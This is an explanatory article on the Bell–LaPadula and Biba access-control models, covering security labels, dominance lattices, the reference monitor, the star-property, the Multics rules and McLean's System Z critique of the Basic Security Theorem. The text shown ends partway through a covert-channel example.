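# The Bell–LaPadula and Biba models: security labels for secrecy and integrity

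## What are security labels, and why did the military want computers to enforce them?

The Bell–LaPadula and Biba models are sets of rules a computer uses to decide which programs may read or change which files. Every file and every running program has a label, and the computer compares the two labels before it allows an access. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US Air Force, developed their model between 1973 and 1976. Its labels rank information by secrecy, and its rules keep secrets from people not cleared for them. Kenneth Biba's model followed in 1977 and uses labels that rank data and programs by reliability. Its rules keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data.

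### One computer, many clearances

In the early 1960s the armed forces protected classified data in a computer much as they protected paper, by locking the whole machine in a place that outsiders could hardly enter. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), the report of a Defense Science Board task force, described this isolation as the traditional principle. It worked while a computer ran one job at a time, but it stopped working with time-sharing. A time-sharing machine holds several people's programs in memory at once and switches among them so fast that each person hardly notices the others. Those people may sit at terminals in different cities, and only the operating system keeps their work separate.

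The Military Airlift Command shows why anyone wanted such a machine for classified work. It ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but on rare occasions the same aircraft and crews flew a classified mission. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that by 1970 the command wanted to handle both on its new mainframes. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), the command estimated that less than one per cent of its data was classified.

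That study came from a panel that the Air Force convened in 1972. Its first volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), traced the problem to the sharing of computers among users "not uniformly cleared". The Air Force could avoid the problem, at extra cost, by buying separate computers for separate work or by investigating and clearing every user up to the level of the most secret item on the machine. Even a terminal used only for unclassified work could end up needing a vault and encryption equipment. The panel thought the Air Force might cut the cost of running these systems by 20 to 40 per cent through multilevel security, in which one system handles information of several classifications for users who hold different clearances.

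### Why checking the user is not enough

A computer can ask for a user's password and look up what that user may do, but people access files through programs, not directly. Writers on security therefore distinguish the user, a human being, from the *subject*, an active process or program that acts for a user. One user may have several subjects running at once. An *object* is a passive container of information, such as a file.

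Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example of why the distinction matters. Tom owns a file named PRIVATE. He lets Dick read it, but not Harry, and Dick would never pass it on. However, Dick edits his text with a program that Harry wrote. The editor works normally, but while Dick has PRIVATE open, it also copies the contents into a second file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. The operating system allows every step because the editor runs with Dick's rights, and Dick may read PRIVATE, create files and share the files he creates.

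Harry's editor is a Trojan horse, a program with a visible, useful function and a hidden one that works against the person running it. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, credits the term to Dan Edwards, who represented the National Security Agency on Anderson's panel. Landwehr also explains that the old regulations had never had to deal with Trojan horses because they assumed people used safes, pens and typewriters, and a pencil cannot copy a document to a stranger unless the person holding it cooperates.

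Checking Dick more carefully would not help, since he is who he says he is and means no harm. The weakness is that Tom's permissions are *discretionary* controls, which let the owner of an object decide who may use it. Anyone who can read the file can copy it and then owns the copy. The system applies *mandatory* controls to every subject, and no ordinary user can waive them, so a Trojan horse running with a user's rights cannot waive them either. People who handled secret papers already followed both kinds of control. The law forbade them to give a document to anyone without the right clearance, and they then had to judge whether a cleared colleague needed to see it. A computer that follows this pattern allows an access only if both kinds of control permit it. Mandatory controls only restrict the flow of information between different labels, though, so they would not have protected Tom's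 file if Harry had held the same clearance as Dick.

If Tom himself ran Harry's editor, the Trojan horse in it could change PRIVATE as easily as leak it. *Confidentiality* concerns the disclosure of information and *integrity* concerns its modification. Sandhu gives the example of a missile, where confidentiality means that the enemy cannot find out the target coordinates and integrity means that the enemy cannot alter them. The military regulations, and the early 1970s reports on enforcing them with computers, dealt mainly with disclosure. Integrity labels came later, with the direction of the rules reversed.

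### What a label contains

The American military sorts information into four ranks by the damage its disclosure would do: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The rank on a document is part of its *classification*. A person's *clearance* shows the rank up to which investigators have judged them trustworthy. Higher clearances require longer investigations.

A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it, and hardly anyone needs to know everything classified Secret. For some subjects, the military therefore restricts access further with *compartments*, formal need-to-know groups that cut across classification levels. Landwehr's example is a compartment called NUCLEAR for information about nuclear weapons. A document may belong to several compartments, and a reader must hold a clearance for each one.

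A *security level* consists of a rank and a possibly empty set of compartments. Users, subjects and objects can all carry such a label, so a computer can compare their labels.

### Dominance and lattices

Write a label as (r, K), where r is the rank and K the set of compartments. The comparison is then:

(r₁, K₁) *dominates* (r₂, K₂) if and only if r₁ ≥ r₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

In words, the first rank is at least as high as the second, and the first set contains every compartment in the second. Dominance is a partial order. Each label dominates itself; two labels that dominate each other are identical; and if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. These properties follow from the same properties of ≥ and ⊇. The order is only partial because some labels are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other.

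Suppose there are two ranks, Secret (S) and Top Secret (TS), and two compartments, A and B. Each rank can be paired with four sets of compartments (none, A, B, or both), which gives 2 × 4 = 8 labels. In the diagram, a label dominates every label you can reach from it by a downward path.

```
                TS {A,B}
               /    |    \
            /       |       \
     TS {A}      S {A,B}     TS {B}
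        |  \     /     \     /  |
        |    \ /         \ /    |
        |     X           X     |
        |    / \         / \    |
        |  /     \     /     \  |
      S {A}       TS {}       S {B}
            \       |       /
               \    |    /
                  S {}
```

(TS, {A}) dominates (S, {A}) because it has a higher rank and the same compartment, so the two labels are comparable. (TS, {A}) and (S, {B}) are incomparable because the first lacks compartment B and the second has a lower rank. A general with a Top Secret clearance and access only to A therefore may not read a Secret file in B.

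A *lattice* is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, or *join*, and a greatest lower bound, or *meet*. For security levels the formulas are short, and *Examples of Lattices*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives them in this form:

- join: the higher of the two ranks, with the union of the compartments;
- meet: the lower of the two ranks, with the intersection of the compartments.

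The join of the two labels is (max(r₁, r₂), K₁ ∪ K₂). This label dominates both originals. Any other label that dominates both must have a rank at least as high as each of theirs and contain all their compartments, so it also dominates the join. The proof for the meet is the same argument with the order reversed.

The incomparable labels (TS, {A}) and (S, {B}) have the join (TS, {A, B}) and the meet (S, {}). If an analyst writes a summary that draws on one file at each level, the summary must carry the join, so a person cleared for only one of the two sources may not open it. If holders of either clearance must be able to read a notice, its label must be the meet or lower.

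The join of two labels can be too low for the combined information. Landwehr's example is a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each might be Unclassified alone and the pair might be Top Secret, but the join of two Unclassified labels is Unclassified. A person has to catch this, because the sensitivity depends on what the two pieces mean together, which no formula over labels can detect.

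Lattices also grow quickly. Four ranks and eight compartments give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, but few of them need to be used. Sandhu reproduces a lattice, based on common military practice, that has that many ranks and compartments but only 21 labels.

### The reference monitor

A label protects information only as well as the system that checks it, and the operating systems of 1972 offered poor protection. Their designers had guarded against accidents and programming errors, not against users who wrote programs to break in. Anderson's panel noted that every known "tiger team", a group hired to test a system by attacking it, had so far succeeded. A failed attack would have proved little, because the next attacker might find a hole that the team had missed.

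The panel proposed to build the defence around a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference by a subject to an object against the accesses that the subject is authorised to make. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that carries this out:

1. It must be tamper-proof. Otherwise an attacker can simply change the checks.
2. It must always run. If some programs can bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
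3. It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

The third requirement ruled out the machines then on sale. Anderson's example was the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself was the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

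The panel listed the limits of the reference monitor concept. The concept assumes that the system has correctly identified each user, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that the communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. It also doesn't specify a policy, since a reference monitor can enforce any table of permissions, good or bad. The panel's development plan therefore began with a model, a precise statement of what "secure" would mean.

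### Labels as rules about flow

Checking whether a program may open a file does not control where the program then puts the contents. ADEPT-50, a late-1960s time-sharing system that ran in the Pentagon, compared ranks and compartments before letting a job open a file. Landwehr points out that a Trojan horse could still copy classified information into an existing unclassified file.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, based the model on how information moves between labels. The relation A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. For security levels, A → B holds exactly when B dominates A. Denning argued that any sensible flow policy forms a lattice under four assumptions: the set of labels is finite, the flow relation is a partial order, there is a lowest label whose information may flow anywhere, and combined information takes the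 least upper bound of the labels of its parts.

The argument for these assumptions is mostly consistency. If a program may copy a value from A to B and then from B to C, it is pointless to forbid copying directly from A to C. If information may flow both ways between two labels, one of them is redundant. Under these assumptions, when every single operation respects the flow relation, so does every sequence of operations. This is a large advantage over general tables of permissions, because Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had recently proved that no general procedure can decide whether such a table will ever let a given right leak to a given subject.

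Thinking about flow also exposed leaks that involve no copying. If b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", b ends up as 0 exactly when a was 0. Anyone who reads b then learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an *implicit* flow. A safe program may contain the statement only if information may flow from a's label to b's label, and a compiler can check this before the program runs.

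This argument also holds when the labels stand for something other than military secrecy. Denning's examples include medical, financial and criminal records, and the same mathematics was later used for integrity.

### The order of the reports

Ware's report appeared first, in February 1970, but remained classified until 1975. Between August and November 1972, three Air Force officers wrote the working papers that became *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems* (Schell, Downey and Popek, 1973). Anderson's two-volume study is dated October 1972. The officers asked for complete mediation, isolation and simplicity, which are Anderson's three requirements under other names. Their foreword lists Anderson's study and Bell and LaPadula's first paper among the efforts that their ideas had influenced.

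Bell came to the model through the same findings. According to a summary of his talk by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, Bell said that about a dozen tactics accounted for nearly every successful break-in on record, which suggested that an abstract treatment could cover them. The first volume of the resulting work, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), came out in November of that year. It treats subjects as "surrogates for the users" and defines a compromise as access to information without the proper clearance or without a need to know. Further volumes followed, and in 1976 Bell and LaPadula published a unified version fitted to Multics, a time-sharing system whose hardware already checked each reference to memory. Biba's report on integrity came out a year later.

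## What do "no read up" and "no write down" require?

Bell and LaPadula treated a computer as a state machine. When a subject makes a request, the system answers and either moves to a new state or stays in the current one. A state records which subjects have access to which objects, along with the permissions and labels the system needs to check that access, but not what the files contain. The first volume recorded current accesses as pairs of a subject and an object, which showed that a process had a file open but not whether it was reading or changing the file. The second volume added the kind of access. The third, written by Bell alone and dated April 1974, added a current level for each subject and arranged the objects in a tree.

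### The four parts of a state

Bell wrote a state as (b, M, f, H).

- b is the set of current accesses. It consists of triples (s, o, x), each meaning that subject s now has object o open in mode x.
- M is the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The entry M[s, o] lists the modes in which s has permission to use o.
- f is a group of functions that assign security levels. Each subject has a clearance and a current level, and each object has a classification. Below, these are clearance(s), current(s) and level(o).
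- H is the object hierarchy, which gives for each object the set of objects directly below it.

Permission and access are different here. If a subject has permission to read a thousand files and has two of them open, M has a thousand entries for it and b has two triples. The security properties are conditions on b.

A subject's current level is the level at which it is working now. Its clearance must always dominate its current level, so a subject with a Top Secret clearance may work at Secret or Unclassified.

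Bell took the hierarchy from Multics directories. No object may sit directly below two others, and no chain of objects may loop back on itself, so the objects form trees. The hierarchy also determines who may change M. A subject with write access to a directory can grant and withdraw permissions for the objects directly below it.

Directories need their own labels because they contain the names of files, and a name can be secret. Bell added a condition he called *compatibility*, which requires the level of an object to dominate the level of the directory above it. Multics reached a file by following a path down from the root directory, so an Unclassified file below a Secret directory would have been useless to Unclassified subjects unless an extra mechanism protected the directory while they passed through it. Bell doubted that a small security kernel could include such a mechanism.

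The state (b, M, f, H) does not force a program to use only the accesses recorded in b. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in more familiar notation and spelled out the assumption that connects it to a real machine. A subject's operation may change only objects that the subject has open for alteration. Its output, and any new values it stores, may depend only on objects that the subject has open for observation. The reference monitor is responsible for enforcing this. If the hardware or the operating system lets a program touch an object without a matching triple in b, information can leak even when the state satisfies the properties.

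### Four modes of access

To *observe* an object means to extract information from it, and to *alter* it means to insert information into it. Bell and LaPadula defined four access modes by combining the two.

| Mode | Observes | Alters |
|---|---|---|
| e (execute) | no | no |
| r (read) | yes | no |
| a (append) | no | yes |
| w (write) | yes | yes |

The names "write" and "append" are easy to misread. Write access also lets a subject read. Append access lets a subject alter a file in any way without observing it, which includes overwriting the file as well as adding to the end. Knowles (1985), in *A Discussion Of Formal Models*, called both names unfortunate.

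Execute access is even stranger, because running a program on an ordinary computer reveals something about its contents through its results. According to a footnote in the 1976 report, quoted by Rushby, hardware does not typically implement this abstract mode. Multics did not rely on it for running programs. According to *Multics Security Model* (Tague and Margulies, 1985), the design document that matched the working system to the model, a process also needed read permission to execute a program, and its level had to dominate the program's.

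Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, stressed that the modes are abstract. Anyone who applies the model has to work out whether each operation of a real system observes, alters or does both. An operation can't be matched to a mode just because they share a name. In Multics, "append" permission on a directory let a process create files there, but the designers classed it as the model's write because it involved both reading and changing the directory.

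### The three properties as formulas

From here on, ≥ between two security levels means "dominates". Bell and LaPadula call a state secure if the following three properties hold for every triple (s, o, x) in b.

The *simple security property*, or "no read up":

if x is r or w, then clearance(s) ≥ level(o).

The *star-property*, or "no write down", which applies when s is an untrusted subject:

if x is r or w, then current(s) ≥ level(o);
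if x is a or w, then level(o) ≥ current(s).

The *discretionary security property*:

x is in M[s, o].

Bell traced the simple security property directly to the published military regulations on access to classified documents. The discretionary property represents informal need-to-know. Bell described the star-property as derived, and he and LaPadula added it to stop information from flowing into objects at the wrong level.

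For an untrusted subject, the star-property settles what each mode allows:

- to read an object, the subject must be working at the object's level or at one that dominates it;
- to append to an object, it must be working at the object's level or at one that the object's level dominates;
- to write an object, it must meet both conditions, and since two levels that dominate each other are identical, it must be working at exactly the object's level.

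The nickname "no write down" describes only half of the star-property. The other half bans reading up, as simple security does, but is stricter because it uses the subject's current level instead of its clearance. Since clearance(s) ≥ current(s), any subject with current(s) ≥ level(o) also has clearance(s) ≥ level(o), so an untrusted subject that obeys the star-property also obeys simple security. Knowles complained that the 1976 report should have pointed this out, since a reader who sees the clearance in one rule and the current level in another may take the difference for a misprint. Simple security adds a restriction only for trusted subjects, which are exempt from the star-property.

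### A subject working below its clearance

Suppose there are two compartments, N for nuclear weapons and C for cryptography. An untrusted subject has the clearance (Top Secret, {N, C}) and is working at (Secret, {N}). The access matrix permits it to use four objects in every mode, so only the labels can restrict its access to them.

| Level of the object | Read | Append | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
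| Confidential {N} | yes | no | no |
| Secret {N} | yes | yes | yes |
| Top Secret {N} | no | yes | no |
| Secret {C} | no | no | no |

The subject may read the Confidential {N} object because the subject's clearance and current level both dominate the object's level. The star-property forbids appending or writing to that object, because either would move information down from Secret. The Secret {N} object is at the subject's current level, so every access mode satisfies the star-property.

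The subject cannot read the Top Secret {N} object, even though its clearance dominates that level and simple security would permit the read. The star-property forbids it because the subject is working at Secret. The subject may still append to the object, since the object's level dominates the subject's current level, but it may not write to the object, because write access includes reading.

Secret {C} has the same rank as the current level, but the two levels are incomparable. The subject may not read the object because the current level lacks C, and may not alter it because the object's level lacks N. The clearance is again high enough, so only the star-property forbids this access.

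All the refusals in the table come from the star-property. A trusted subject with the same clearance could read and write all four objects. Under the discretionary property, the system would also refuse to let the subject read the Secret {N} object if M[s, o] lacked r, even though the labels match exactly.

If the subject needs material from both Secret objects, it can move to the join of their levels, (Secret, {N, C}). There it may read both objects and the Confidential one, but it may not alter any of the four. It may write only to objects that carry both compartments.

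### How the star-property got its current level

The star-property in the second volume, from 1973, made no use of a current level. It compared the objects that a subject had open with one another:

if s has o₁ open for observation and o₂ open for alteration, then level(o₂) ≥ level(o₁).

This expresses the aim directly. A program that can read o₁ and alter o₂ might copy from one to the other, so o₂ must be at least as secret as o₁. But checking it is laborious, because each time a subject asks to read another file, the system must compare that file with everything the subject has open for alteration. If the subject asks for write access, the system must compare the file with everything the subject has open for alteration or observation.

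In the third volume, Bell showed that most of these comparisons are redundant. Suppose a subject has two objects open for writing. Writing both observes and alters an object, so each object's level must dominate the other's, which makes the levels equal. All the objects that a subject has open for writing therefore share one level, L, and its other accesses need only be compared with L. L must dominate the level of every object open for reading, and the level of every object open for appending must dominate L.

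The converse makes the shortcut safe. Pick a level for the subject and require that it dominate everything the subject observes and that everything the subject alters dominate it. Then for any observed o₁ and altered o₂,

level(o₂) ≥ current(s) ≥ level(o₁),

and the old pairwise condition follows by transitivity. The system can store the pivot as the subject's current level and compare each new object with that alone. A subject with thirty files open needs one comparison of levels for the thirty-first. The long check of every open object moves to the rule for changing the current level, which Bell expected subjects to invoke much less often.

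The two versions are not quite equivalent. Under the pairwise form, the subject in the example could read the Top Secret {N} object as long as it had nothing open for alteration, because there would be no pair to compare. Under the newer form, it must first raise its current level. Bell thought the newer form lost little generality. In the same volume, he also limited the star-property to untrusted subjects, whereas the earlier version had applied to all subjects.

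Bell's 1988 paper gives another version in which each subject has two levels, a maximum for viewing and a minimum for altering. If the two are equal, the conditions are the same as those for a single current level. If the maximum is higher, the subject can move information downward, but only between those two levels.

### Why the star-property restricts programs

A general with a Top Secret clearance who is working at the Unclassified level can type a Top Secret fact into an Unclassified letter. No condition on b prevents this, because the fact comes from the general's memory, not from an object. The military relies on the general's judgement here, as it did with paper, but it has not vetted the general's text editor.

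The 1976 report justifies "no write down" as a defense against a "malicious program." In the passage that Rushby quotes, such a program passes classified information along by putting it in a container with a lower label than the information requires. The formulas treat people and programs alike, and Rushby calls both "users." He adds that the difference matters when someone interprets the model for a real system.

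The rule can stop Harry's editor, described in the previous section, from leaking Tom's file PRIVATE to Harry. Suppose PRIVATE is now Secret, Dick is working at Secret and Harry is cleared only for Confidential. The editor can still read PRIVATE while Dick has the file open, but it can copy the text only into files whose level dominates Secret, which Harry may not read. Even if the editor grants Harry permission in the access matrix, simple security will still stop him. If Dick instead runs the editor in a session at Confidential, it can write files that Harry may read, but it cannot open PRIVATE.

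In the third volume, Bell argued that a subject that can observe a more secret object and alter a less secret one might mix their contents. The label on the less secret object would then no longer match what the object holds, and the system could no longer control access to the information correctly. Bell concluded that the system must refuse this combination of accesses, whether or not any copying takes place. The rule therefore guards against bugs and unexpected side effects as well as malice, but it also stops programs that would never have copied anything.

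In Multics, users chose their current level when they logged in. According to Tague and Margulies, the system then created a process, the only kind of subject in Multics, and stored the chosen level with it. The level could not exceed any of four maximums, which were set for the user, the project, that user on that project and the communication channel. A general with a Top Secret clearance who connected over a channel limited to Confidential could work no higher than Confidential.

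### Blind writing upward

A Secret subject may alter a Top Secret object even though it may not read it. This is consistent with the properties' purpose of preventing disclosure, because information that moves up from Secret to Top Secret reaches only readers who are also cleared for Secret. Simple security does not apply, because the subject observes nothing, and the access satisfies the star-property because the object's level dominates the subject's. For example, a person working at a low level can send a report to someone at a higher level without being able to read the recipient's other mail.

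Append access includes overwriting, so a Secret program with the right permission could replace a Top Secret file with nonsense. Under the constraints Rushby spelled out, the program's output may not depend on the file's contents, so the program could not read what it had destroyed. Only the discretionary property might stop this, but a Trojan horse runs with its user's permissions, so it can overwrite any file that its user could. Knowles noted that the model was never meant to deal with the integrity of a system, and its formulas include no measure of whether a program is fit to change a file.

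Multics restricted writing more than the model does. A process could write to a segment, the Multics unit of storage, only if both had the same level. Information could still move upward. A process could put a message in a mailbox at its own level or a higher one, or wake another process whose level dominated its own and pass it 72 bits of data. Both methods gave the recipient something to read without overwriting its files.

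### Two of the Multics rules

The properties describe a secure state but do not determine how a system should respond to a request, so the 1976 report supplies eleven rules. Four cover getting access, one for each mode, and a fifth covers releasing it. The others cover giving and rescinding permission, creating and deleting objects, and changing the current level of a subject or the level of an object. McLean (1987) emphasises that the report presents these rules as "one specific solution", fitted to a design based on Multics. Another system could satisfy the same properties with different rules.

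Each rule takes a request and the present state and returns a decision and a next state. For *get-read*, subject s asks to read object o, and the system checks three conditions:

1. M[s, o] contains r.
2. clearance(s) ≥ level(o).
3. Either s is trusted or current(s) ≥ level(o).

If all three hold, the decision is "yes" and the system adds (s, o, r) to b. Otherwise the decision is "no" and the state does not change. This rule keeps a secure state secure because each property is a condition on single triples, get-read adds only one triple, and the three checks apply the three properties to that triple. Bell and LaPadula proved that if the initial state has the properties and every rule preserves them, then every later state has them too.

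To *change its current level*, subject s asks to move to a level L. The 1976 rule, as Knowles restates it, has two conditions:

1. clearance(s) ≥ L.
2. Either s is trusted or every access that s now has would satisfy the star-property if its current level were L.

The 1974 version compared a subject's new current level with its clearance only within a test that trusted subjects skip. Read literally, it let a trusted subject set its current level above its clearance, which the definition of a state forbids. The 1976 version applies the comparison to every subject.

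Suppose the subject from the example has the Confidential {N} object open for reading and the Secret {N} object open for writing, and now tries to read the Top Secret {N} object. Get-read denies the request because condition 3 fails. The subject then requests a move to (Top Secret, {N}). Its clearance is high enough, and the new level dominates that of the object it is reading. But the system denies this request too, because the subject has the Secret object open for writing, which requires the subject and object to have equal levels. The subject must release the Secret object and request the level change again. The system then raises its level, and get-read succeeds.

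The subject must release the Top Secret object before it can return to Secret. However, the rule checks only open objects, and Knowles warned that a program could carry text down in its own memory unless the system also labelled and checked that memory.

Withdrawing a permission by only deleting its entry from M would leave the state insecure if the subject still had the object open in that mode, because the discretionary property applies to current accesses. The rule for rescinding permission therefore removes the matching triple from b at the same time. In Multics, the hardware checked each reference to a segment against a stored record of the process's access. When a change in permissions might have made that record wrong, the software invalidated it, and the system had to work out the access again.

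Knowles found that the rules also made ordinary editing awkward. To create a file, an untrusted subject must alter the directory that will hold it, so the directory's level must dominate the subject's current level. Compatibility requires the file's level to dominate the directory's. To edit the file, the subject needs write access, which requires its current level to equal the file's. All three levels must therefore be equal, or the subject must raise its level between creating the file and editing it. Multics gave every segment the level of its directory and let a process create a new directory at a higher level, so users kept files of different levels in different directories.

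## Does obeying the Bell–LaPadula rules make a system secure?

In Bell and LaPadula's proof that a secure system stays secure, "secure" means only that every current access satisfies the three properties. In the 1980s John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory showed that a system can meet this definition and still let every user read every secret.

### The Basic Security Theorem

Bell and LaPadula called their result the Basic Security Theorem. McLean (1985), in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, restated it roughly as follows. Suppose an action takes the system from the state (b, M, f, H) to the state (b*, M*, f*, H*). The theorem places two conditions on the action:

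1. Every triple that is in b* but was not in b satisfies the three properties under the new levels f* and the new permissions M*.
2. If a triple in b would violate one of the properties under f* and M*, that triple is not in b*.

A system is secure, meaning that all its states are secure, if and only if its initial state is secure and each of its actions meets both conditions.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. The initial state is secure by assumption. Suppose the state after n actions is secure, and pick any triple in the state after the next action. If the action added this triple, condition 1 guarantees that it satisfies the properties. If the triple was there before, it still satisfies the properties, because condition 2 requires the action to remove any triple that the new levels or permissions turn into a violation. The new state is therefore secure. Conversely, an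 action that breaks either condition leaves a violating triple in b*, so the system reaches an insecure state.

The version printed in 1976 mistakenly covered only the states after the first action, so a system could start in an insecure state, move to a secure one and still count as secure. Bell later called the error "real but not devastating".

Taken together, the two conditions require only that each action lead to a secure state. McLean thought the theorem too obvious to help anyone build a secure system. Bell and LaPadula had not claimed much for it. They wanted to show that security is inductive, meaning that a system can maintain it by checking each new state. By contrast, they thought deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever, was harder to rule out. McLean replied that a similar theorem holds for deadlock. Rushby noted that Bell and LaPadula made no further use of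 their result. Others, however, cited it as a reason to trust the model over its rivals.

### The same proof with the star-property reversed

When McLean told Marv Schaefer, another security researcher, about his doubts, Schaefer turned the star-property around and challenged him to prove the theorem for the result. The reversed property is:

if x is w, then current(s) ≥ level(o).

A subject working at Secret may now write to an Unclassified file, for which McLean's example was the *Washington Post*. The simple security and discretionary properties are unchanged, so a program can read a Secret file and copy it to any lower level.

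The inductive proof still works if one replaces "star-property" with "reversed property" throughout, because no step depends on what the property requires. McLean added that it would also work if users could read only files classified above their clearances. Rushby made the more general point that any property someone can check by examining a state has its own Basic Security Theorem.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the star-property to its opposite. That reason has to come from the argument about Trojan horses, which is not part of the mathematics. McLean thought the real problems were whether a definition captures what people mean by security and whether an actual machine meets it. He complained that the field had come to expect every new model to include its own version of the theorem, and that proving these wasted time.

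### System Z

In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) looked for a better test of the definition. Logicians gain confidence in a proof system by showing that it can derive exactly the formulas that are logically true. McLean wanted a similar match between two independent definitions of security, one about states and one about actions.

Under McLean's definition of a secure action, an action that opens a file may not change any levels or permissions. An action that changes a level may not change anything else, and it must not turn an existing access into a violation. McLean proved that a system that starts in a secure state and takes only secure actions stays in secure states. But a system can also stay in secure states while taking actions that are not secure, and his example was a system he called System Z.

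System Z has one kind of action. When subject s requests access to object o in mode x, the system does three things:

1. It lowers every subject and every object to the lowest level.
2. It adds x to M[s, o].
3. It adds (s, o, x) to b.

Suppose Harry, who is cleared for Confidential, asks to read Tom's Secret file PRIVATE. The get-read rule would refuse. System Z makes PRIVATE and everything else Unclassified, gives Harry permission and opens the file. The new state satisfies all three properties:

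- *Simple security.* Harry's clearance and the file's level are now both Unclassified, and every level dominates itself.
- *Star-property.* Harry's current level equals the file's level, which satisfies the condition for every mode.
- *Discretionary security.* The system has just entered the permission in M.

Accesses that were already open also satisfy the rules, since their levels are now equal and their permissions have not changed. The same is true after each later request, so System Z always stays in a secure state, yet anyone can read any file by asking for it.

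The three properties compare present labels with present accesses, not with earlier labels, so a system can satisfy them by relabelling a file instead of protecting it. McLean concluded that no definition based only on secure states could be adequate. Bell objected that a single example cannot support such a general claim, but the example is easy to extend. A machine that has only ever held Unclassified files is secure by any reasonable standard. Any definition that accepts its states must also accept System Z's, unless the state includes a record of earlier labels.

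### The appeals to tranquility and to the Multics rules

McLean first presented System Z in June 1986 in *Computer Security Forum*, a newsletter circulated over the Arpanet, and readers argued about it there until December. Some said that the model implicitly included *tranquility*, the principle that levels do not change during use. Under that principle, PRIVATE would have to stay Secret, so System Z could not begin by downgrading it.

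McLean answered that the 1976 report does not mention tranquility and that its eleventh rule, which changes the level of an object, violates the principle. He also thought a model that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use. Bell pointed out that the first volume, from 1973, included the principle, and he distinguished two forms of it. Under *strong tranquility*, the levels of objects never change after the initial state. Under *weak tranquility*, they change only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly requests it.

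Strong tranquility rules out System Z. Weak tranquility rules out McLean's version of it, because Harry asked to read a file, not to relabel the whole system. But if a separate command relabels everything and every subject has the authority to use it, weak tranquility holds and the secrets still get out. The value of weak tranquility therefore depends on who has the authority to relabel, which the three properties do not cover. Bell's two forms of tranquility also apply only to objects. A system could raise Harry's clearance and current level to Secret whenever he asked without changing any file's label, so clearances have to be stable too.

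Other readers appealed to the eleven Multics rules, which do not allow anything like System Z. McLean replied that the rules are only one way to satisfy the definition of security, and can have features that the definition does not require. Similarly, the point (3, 4) lies five units from the origin and its coordinates add up to 7, but not every point at that distance has coordinates that add up to 7. If every secure system had to follow the rules, the definition would also be redundant, since any system that follows them already satisfies it.

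Rushby's analysis of the eleventh rule supports McLean. One of the rule's conditions forbids untrusted subjects to lower an object's level. Rushby called this condition "utterly essential" to any real security, although the proof that the rule preserves the three properties does not need it. Bell and LaPadula included this safeguard against downgrading in the rule but not in their definition of security.

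A third group was untroubled because they saw the model as only a framework for describing systems, so that conforming to it was no evidence that a system was secure. McLean answered that the profession did not treat the model that way. The Defense Department's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers stated that the star-property was sufficient to prevent Trojan horses from compromising information, which System Z shows is false.

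### Bell's account of what a model is for

Bell replied in 1988 that McLean had misunderstood the purpose of a model. In physics, a model leaves out detail so that people can analyse the problem that interests them. Nobody faults Newton's account of the solar system for omitting the weak nuclear force. Bell and LaPadula had defined "security" within their model to cover three aspects of it, and had written that there were others. Anyone who wanted to exclude System Z could add a property that did so.

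Bell also argued that a designer may want System Z's relabelling step. He imagined a modeller who finds a rule in a new design that regrades every object to the lowest level, and asks the designer whether she meant to include it. If she didn't, they remove it. But she may be building a machine for forward observers, who carry it on their backs and must destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to overrun them. The machine overwrites every file and then marks the files Unclassified. According to Bell, numerous accredited systems had such a function. The model represents the relabelling but not the overwriting, because its states do not record what files contain.

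Bell's last argument was that a mismatch between two definitions does not show which is wrong. Suppose someone defines a greatest common divisor of two numbers as any number that all their common divisors divide. By that definition, 0, 2 and −2 are all greatest common divisors of 4 and 6. A second definition excludes 0, and a third also excludes −2. The three definitions disagree, but Bell did not think this made any of them unsound.

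Bell is right that the model is useful for analysis and that a flat ban on relabelling would be a mistake. But the forward observers' machine satisfies the model whether or not it overwrites the files first. The three properties cannot distinguish a safe machine from an unsafe one, so the modeller has to ask the designer. For anyone who wants to know whether a system will keep secrets, this concedes McLean's main point. The comparison with divisors is also weaker than it looks, because McLean's case doesn't rest only on a mismatch between definitions. System Z gives Secret files to a person with a Confidential clearance, which is what Bell and LaPadula set out to prevent.

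McLean admitted that his own definition has a similar gap. Under it, a system can lower a file's level while nobody has the file open and then let a user open it in a later action, doing in two steps what System Z does in one. He suggested that there may be no single concept of security to define, and that modellers should work out what security means for each application. In *The Algebra of Security*, McLean (1988) later developed a general framework for models that allow levels to change.

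### Two leaks that the Multics rules permit

Unlike System Z, the Multics rules were a serious design, and Bell and LaPadula had shown that they preserve the three properties. Rushby described how a Trojan horse can still use two of the rules to leak information.

P. S. Tasker of MITRE found the leak in the rule for changing a subject's current level. Suppose a Trojan horse working at Secret is designed to pass the eight bits 01000001 down to Unclassified. It has permission to read eight Unclassified files.

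1. It reads the bits from a Secret file.
2. It opens the second and eighth Unclassified files for reading, to match the positions of the 1s.
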